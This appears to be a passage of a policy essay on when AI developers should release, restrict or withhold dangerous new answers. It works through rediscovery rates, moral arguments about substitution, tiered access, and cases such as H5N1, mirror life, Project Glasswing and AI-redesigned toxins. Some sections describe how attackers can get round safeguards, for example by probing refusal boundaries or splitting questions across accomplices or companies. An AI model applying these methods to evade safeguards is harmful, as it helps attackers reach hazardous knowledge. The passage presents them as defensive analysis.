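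In that situation, the lead time depends less on how hard the answer is to find than on how soon a competitor has an equally capable system. An answer that would take human scientists thirty years has a lead time of about eight months if such a system arrives in eight months and someone asks it the same question. The developer has to forecast when that will happen, and forecasts about secretive competitors are poor. The gap between developers could also widen if the leading system speeds up its developer's research, and the 4 to 14 months seen in cybersecurity would then be too low an estimate.

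A developer could collect some evidence about r by keeping a set of harmless new answers secret, such as minor theorems, and checking how often outsiders publish the same results. Suppose it keeps 1,000 answers secret for six months, which makes 500 answer-years, and nobody else finds any of them. If r were as high as 0.006, the chance of seeing no rediscoveries would be only 5 per cent, so r is probably lower. But minor theorems may attract less effort than weapons or software flaws, and the rate could rise if a rival system came out after the six months ended. Without such evidence, a developer has to guess r, and one that wants to release an answer has a reason to guess high.

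Sometimes the guess doesn't matter much. In the hospital case, keeping quiet while the maker writes a fix reduces exposure whatever the value of r. Even at r = 20, it cuts average exposure from 91 days to 73. The guess matters most when no defence is coming, or when secrecy would do honest users a lot of harm. A developer with no reference class can try rates from 0.01 to 10 and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the developer should say that the decision depends on a guess.

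### "Someone else will supply it anyway"

If r is high, the developer may argue that others will soon supply the same dangerous answer, so its own release makes no difference. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). The excuse has some force if we judge an act only by its consequences and somebody else would do exactly the same thing. Glover contrasts this with a principle he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. He also stresses that a refusal can have side effects, such as influencing what other people do.

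The excuse that someone else would release the knowledge anyway is strongest when that release is certain, immediate and beyond the developer's influence. If another researcher will publish the same flaw tomorrow whatever anyone says, publishing it today gives attackers at most an extra day to use it. But publishing today also loses most of its benefit to honest users, since they would get the same information from the other researcher. The remaining benefit goes mainly to the developer, such as revenue or prestige.

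The excuse that someone else would release the same thing anyway becomes suspect when several suppliers can each cite the others, as with the two companies that each released a dangerous model because they expected the other to. Once both had decided to release, they could have prevented the harm only by both holding back.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) explains what is wrong here. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither changed whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here, that group includes both companies.

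Parfit's test also shows when a supplier is excused. In one of his cases, X gives someone a poison that will kill within minutes. Y then does something that saves another person's life but kills the poisoned victim at once. Y would have held back if the victim had not already been dying. The victim would have lived if X had acted differently, so the smallest group is X alone, which excuses Y. A developer is in Y's position if it releases an answer only after a rival has irreversibly done so, does some good by releasing it, and would otherwise have withheld it. A developer that would have released the answer anyway is not in Y's position, even if a rival released it first. This distinction supports OpenAI's decision to wait for a confirmed release before it relaxes its safeguards.

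Glover has a different case for harms that many people cause in small pieces. A hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but every villager loses lunch. Glover divides the harm, so each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every lunch, which adds up to one whole lunch. This approach fits risk creep, where each release adds a little to the total. It fits substitution less well, because one supplier is enough to do all the harm.

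Even when others would have found the knowledge anyway, they would usually have found it later. Suppose criminals who knew about the hospital flaw would steal £12 million a year until the maker fixed it. At r = 2, with a fix three months away, publishing at once adds an average of 72 days of exposure and so about £2.4 million in losses. If no fix were possible, publishing would bring the thefts forward by an average of six months, at a cost of £6 million.

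A delay can be worth far more when the discovery could cause a catastrophe. If a discovery were certain to kill everyone as soon as it became public, and others would publish it in six months, releasing it now would still take half a year of life from each of about eight billion people. That is four billion years, as much as 100 million people would lose by dying 40 years early. The six months might also have been long enough for someone to find a defence or persuade the others not to publish.

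## Deciding what to release, to whom and when

A developer should first find out how bad the worst plausible outcome is, because even a short delay is so valuable when a discovery could cause a catastrophe. The developer should then check availability, the uplift in outcomes, the lead time and the value to defenders.

### Five checks in order

The severity check can be quick, because most answers have no seriously harmful use. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure that RAND's biosecurity centre has for its own research. A researcher first fills in a form that usually takes less than half an hour. If the project won't produce hazardous information, the researcher has nothing more to fill in. Other projects get scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood and the consequences of misuse, and a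 grid gives a recommendation for each pair of scores.

Atanda and colleagues warn that such a grid can put a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance in the same band. If the outcome is a million deaths, the expected deaths are 100 and 10,000 respectively. Reviewers should therefore leave the worst outcomes out of the grid and calculate their expected harm directly.

Availability comes second, after the severity of the worst outcome. If that outcome is moderate and a would-be attacker could easily find an equally usable version elsewhere, the developer can share the answer without further analysis. A reviewer who began with availability might find every claim in a textbook and approve the answer without noticing how much harm it could do.

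In the third check, the developer compares what a person could do with the answer against what that person could already do by any other route, and in the fourth, estimates how soon others would find the answer. In the fifth, the developer considers who could use it to protect people and how long they would need, because a warning has little defensive value if nobody can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to weigh these defensive benefits, since a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who repairs it.

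### Six possible decisions

Full release suits an answer that adds little to anyone's ability to do serious harm, or one that protects people only if everybody hears about it. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes in the answer. Full release was probably the wrong choice if attackers who had been failing start to succeed by using the published answer. Attacks by people who would have succeeded without it don't count against the decision.

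A developer can also release less detail, which works when the danger is in the specifics. Safe-completion training teaches a model to do this within a single reply. Leaving out details protects nobody if outsiders fill the gap within weeks, and it is too restrictive if honest researchers can't check or use the result.

A third possibility is to give the whole answer to vetted users. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to the level of risk. One example is software that predicts how deadly or contagious a new virus is, which helps vaccine developers but could also help someone design a worse virus. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its life-sciences models. Public-health agencies, national laboratories and other approved institutions get stronger capabilities, and OpenAI monitors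 their use and can narrow or revoke access.

Revoking a laboratory's access to a model stops it from asking new questions, but its staff still remember the old answers. An expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said information was very difficult to control once the government had it, even on a need-to-know basis. Vetting has failed if the material turns up outside the vetted group, or if qualified people give up after waiting months for approval.

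Releasing to defenders first means telling the people who can build a protection, then publishing once it is in place. This is usually best when a protection is feasible and others are likely to find the answer soon. Attacks that begin before the protection is ready are a bad sign, as is a deadline that arrives with nothing repaired.

Delay means withholding the answer until a set date or event, such as the approval of a vaccine. It helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. If nobody does, honest users have gone without the answer with little benefit to anyone.

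Withholding knowledge is justified when the potential harm is severe, no protection is in prospect, and others are unlikely to find the answer soon. An accident or attack that a warning could have prevented would show that withholding was a mistake. In the early 1990s, a computer scientist discovered a way to corrupt the system that matches internet names to addresses, and told only trusted colleagues and a security response centre. Attackers eventually used the same method. He later said that he had been wrong to keep quiet and that doing so had mainly delayed countermeasures.

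When the estimates are close, a developer has good reason to start with a restricted release and set a date to review it, because they can widen access later but cannot take back a publication.

### A fault in the water supply

An engineer asks a superintelligent AI why the controllers at her water-treatment plant sometimes shut down. The AI finds a design fault that 300 plants share. Engineers could use the answer to prevent shutdowns, but an attacker could use it to cause them. All the numbers here are invented.

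A successful attack would leave a city without tap water for several days and cost £50 million, but probably nobody would die. That is serious but recoverable, so the review continues. The controller's manual is public, but no public source describes the fault, and a skilled engineer couldn't find it in a month. The answer is therefore new, and q is zero.

Five groups a year try to shut down a plant. Each has a 1 per cent chance of success by existing methods and would have a 21 per cent chance with the answer. The uplift is 20 percentage points per group, or on average one extra successful attack a year, so each year in which attackers know about an unrepaired fault costs £50 million. The rediscovery rate is 0.5 a year, which gives an average lead time of two years.

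The controllers' manufacturer needs four months to repair the fault. Until then, plants that know about it can take a precaution that prevents the accidental shutdowns but not an attack. Without the precaution, the shutdowns cost £6 million a year in total.

The table uses the exposure formula from the previous section. The maker hears about the fault at once in every row except the last. Publishing the precaution alone gives others a strong hint and raises the rediscovery rate to 6. Sharing the answer with approved researchers adds a leak rate of 2 a year, and sharing it with the plants adds 0.3.

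| Decision | Attacks | Accidents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | £16.7m | £0 | £16.7m |
| Less detail: publish only the precaution | £9.5m | £0 | £9.5m |
| Vetted users: tell approved researchers | £5.4m | £2.0m | £7.4m |
| Defenders first: tell the plants | £2.0m | £0 | £2.0m |
| Delay: tell only the maker until the repair | £1.3m | £2.0m | £3.3m |
| Withhold: tell nobody for five years | £15.3m | £11.0m | £26.3m |

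The developer should tell the plants and the maker about the fault, then publish after the maker repairs it. Withholding it is the worst option because the maker can't start the repair until someone else finds the fault, and there is a 92 per cent chance that someone will within five years.

The rediscovery rate is the hardest number to estimate, but it doesn't change the decision here, because telling the plants is the least harmful option at any rate from 0.01 to 10. The chance of a leak matters more. The table uses roughly a one in ten chance that the secret gets out through the plants within four months. If that chance were above about one in four, the developer should tell only the maker.

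The best choice depends most on whether anyone can repair the fault. Suppose the controllers are too old to update and the plants can't replace them for five years. Over those five years, publishing now costs £250 million, telling only the plants costs £189 million and telling nobody costs £169 million. Telling nobody is best in this case because each extra person who knows might leak the fault and none of them can stop an attack. This is also the only case in which the rediscovery rate matters much. If the rate is above about 2.2 a year, others would find the fault so soon that the developer might as well tell the plants so they can prevent accidents.

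Telling the plant operators first would matter less if publication gave attackers a smaller uplift. If attackers already succeeded 20 per cent of the time by other means, publishing now would cost only about £0.7 million more than telling the operators first. Keeping the information secret across 300 plants for four months might cost more than that.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among humans. The work showed that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic, which nobody had known for certain. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both teams' papers before publication.

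In December 2011, the board recommended removing some details because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. The board met again in late March to consider revised papers and new information, some of it secret. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

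NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The data were "not immediately enabling", because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Knowing about particular mutations might help health officials watch for them in nature. If the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information, other countries might stop sharing theirs. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term, and that existing surveillance was too slow to make much use of information about the mutations.

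Availability hardly features in these reasons. The NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably consider similar experiments. It treated these facts as a reason to write guidelines for future experiments, rather than arguing that publication would add little because the knowledge would soon be widely available. The majority and the minority argued about p₁, the chance of harm if the papers came out, and about the benefit of publishing them.

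It is hard to say how much of the board's change of position came from members rethinking the issue and how much from new facts. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka thought the members had come to understand the research's public-health value better. But the papers had also changed, and the researchers had clarified what their viruses could do. The US health secretary agreed with the board on 20 April 2012, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers appeared within about two months.

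Both sides of the board agreed on the urgent need for a secure way to share such findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. None existed in 2012, so the only realistic options were to publish the findings or withhold them from almost everyone.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can take either a left- or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism. In the worst case, it could spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of these scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had begun as sceptics.

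Publishing the warning was risky because it publicised a possible catastrophe that few people had considered. Kevin Esvelt, who had criticised the horsepox paper for drawing attention to a danger, co-wrote the warning. He had been studying the question for years. Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding his work on biosecurity, including mirror life, in 2019.

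The group justified going public mainly by what people were able to do. Adamala and colleagues judged that mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Their accompanying technical report argued that the people most likely to create it were well-meaning researchers and funders who didn't know the risk, and that a warning would stop them. A malicious group would learn very little that it could use in the near term, and would find it harder to succeed without help from mainstream science.

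In the formula, this argument depends on a low c, the chance that an attacker who has the information succeeds. Availability played a minor part. The article acknowledges that others had already considered the dangers, but adds that nobody had analysed them thoroughly. The decision is a good model for new answers because it would have been just as sound if the group had been the first to think of the danger. A ban on mirror bacteria would also give up little, since there are other ways to make mirror molecules for medicines.

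Researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health. The warning therefore seems to have reached the people it was meant for. Publishing it would look like a mistake if it led somebody to start a mirror-life programme. The argument also weakens as technology improves. AI that speeds up laboratory research could shorten the decade, and the warning will still be public if c rises.

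### Redesigned toxins and tiered access

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered the genes for something dangerous. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI tools could redesign known toxins so that this software would miss them. They worked only on computers, and the redesigned sequences got through. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the researchers then worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months to improve the software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the improved version.

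The material went to defenders first, then to vetted users. The paper's data and code are sorted into several tiers by hazard. A researcher who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and states their identity, institution and purpose. An expert committee reviews the request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that may require secrecy. The rules also allow the material to be opened once the risk has fallen, or transferred to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the system running.

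Availability helped the team decide whom to tell. They reasoned that someone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, team member Jacob Beal compares such people to guests who have already come in. It is too late to keep them out with a door, but that is no reason to leave the way open for everyone else. This applies the counterfactual test separately to each audience. Because q was close to 1 for a specialist in protein design and much lower for most other people, a single decision would have been wrong for one group or the other.

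Leaving out detail can also make a paper harder to publish. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team was trying to stop bad actors from reproducing it. Tiered access solved this problem, but only for the specifics. Anyone can now read that the old software had this weakness, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. The team reduced that risk by waiting for the repair.

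### Software flaws found by AI

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws in their code. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks.

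Anthropic's main reason was that it expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, and thought that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It used this forecast to argue that defenders needed a head start, though a developer could also use such a forecast as an excuse for releasing a model. The forecast was largely right, since Z.ai released a comparable open-weight model four months after Mythos Preview.

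Anthropic follows the software industry's usual timetable for disclosing flaws. It publishes the details of each flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if the repair comes sooner. This gives the maintainer time to act and a reason not to delay. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic at first kept findings within the programme, but changed the terms in May so that partners can now share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

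Repairs soon became the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to a message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, an average increase of about 21 flaws a day since May. It knew of repairs for 629 of them, or 12 per cent.

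That is one sign that releasing to defenders first is going wrong, though the figure is probably too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. If a project can't fix its flaws within 90 days, the timetable exposes its users on a known date. A developer in this position should probably limit its reports to what maintainers can handle and send the worst flaws first. Anthropic does prioritize serious flaws, but it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request.

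In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. If other models were already as good, the head start was shorter than Anthropic thought, though it still made sense to warn defenders.

Anthropic has a partial answer to the complaint about trust. For every flaw that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a description of the flaw. Nobody can feasibly recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged. The list had 7,349 entries in November. A developer could do the same for any answer it keeps secret and later prove what it had known, though this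 wouldn't show whether keeping the secret was wise.

OpenAI took a similar view of Astra. It wanted defenders to find flaws before attackers did, and it restricted its own staff as well as the public. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever stricter security controls were not yet in place. A developer needs rules for its staff too, because those who use a model to produce new answers learn them before any release decision.

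### What a refusal reveals

If a model refuses only when an answer is dangerous, its refusal shows that a dangerous answer exists. Suppose one question in a thousand on some subject has a dangerous answer. The model refuses 95 per cent of those questions and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the harmless ones. After a refusal, the chance that the answer is dangerous has risen from 0.1 per cent to

0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999) ≈ 8.7 per cent.

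If the developer cuts wrongful refusals to one harmless question in ten thousand, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. A more accurate filter is better for honest users, but its refusals also show an attacker more precisely where to search. The attacker can then put the same question to another model or hire an expert, which raises the rediscovery rate, r.

An attacker can also ask a series of closely related questions to find where the refusals begin. Twenty questions that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities can narrow a million candidates to one.

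The best way to keep a refusal from revealing that a dangerous answer exists is to refuse whole categories of questions. OpenAI's ban on steps towards certain weapons works like this, since a refusal shows only that the question was about such weapons. The drawback is that the model also refuses to give honest users harmless answers in those categories. A developer can also have the model answer every question on a sensitive subject with a general reply in the same style. For a similar reason, Anthropic's list of hashes doesn't name the affected project until the disclosure period ends, because the name alone would tell attackers where to look.

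### Safe answers that add up

Suppose an attack needs six pieces of information, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one without help. The chance of finding all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. An answer that supplies one piece doubles this to 3.1 per cent, an uplift of 1.6 points, well below the 5-point limit from the earlier example. A reviewer who treats every question as the attacker's first will approve all six answers in turn, and the chance will reach 100 per cent.

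A reviewer who knows what the person has already received will get a different result. The second answer adds 3.1 points and the third adds 6.3, so the reviewer stops at the third. The third answer's uplift is larger than the first's only because the person already has the other two.

This requires the developer to know who is asking and to remember what they asked before. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which applies banks' rules against money laundering to biological AI, argues that developers need monitoring to detect gradual misuse and identity checks to show who was responsible. Even together, these measures will miss six accomplices who each ask one question, or one person who splits the questions among six companies. They also require a company to keep long records of what honest people asked.

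Anyone can combine a newly published answer with all the earlier ones. After 30 publications, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, and a reviewer who looks at each new answer alone will examine none of these combinations. A superintelligent answerer could publish thousands of answers. The Frontier Model Forum lists cumulative uplift, both for single attackers and for whole populations, among the questions that its members' thresholds leave open.

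### When the most optimistic holder decides

Several developers may hold the same dangerous answer, with each free to publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most favourable view of acting decides for the group, and that member is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

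Suppose publishing an answer would do more harm than good, and seven developers have it. Each is careful, with only a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 per cent.

If the developers had to win a majority vote before publishing, the chance of publication would be about 0.3 per cent. They are equally careful with or without the vote. The vote would make less difference if the developers shared mistakes, and those who rely on similar AI systems for advice may well share many.

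The same problem can occur in reverse when publishing would do good but any of the seven can veto it, because the most pessimistic one then decides. The vote on Fouchier's paper shows how much the decision rule can matter. Twelve of the 18 board members favoured communicating its contents, so letting any one member release the paper would have led to publication, while requiring unanimity would have blocked it.

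Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should talk to each other, or act as though they had to follow the group's decision. If a developer wants to publish but learns that six others with the same information have decided against it, it should suspect its estimate is too optimistic. Microsoft's researchers did something like this when they consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations before publishing, and found that opinions differed.

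The decision is harder when developers don't know who else has the answer. Asking around would reveal the answer, and comparing hashes wouldn't help, because differently worded descriptions of the same discovery produce different hashes. The developers could each describe their most dangerous findings to a trusted body, such as a government office, which would tell them when they held the same one and organise a vote. That office would then hold the most dangerous findings of every developer taking part, so it would need better security than any of them.
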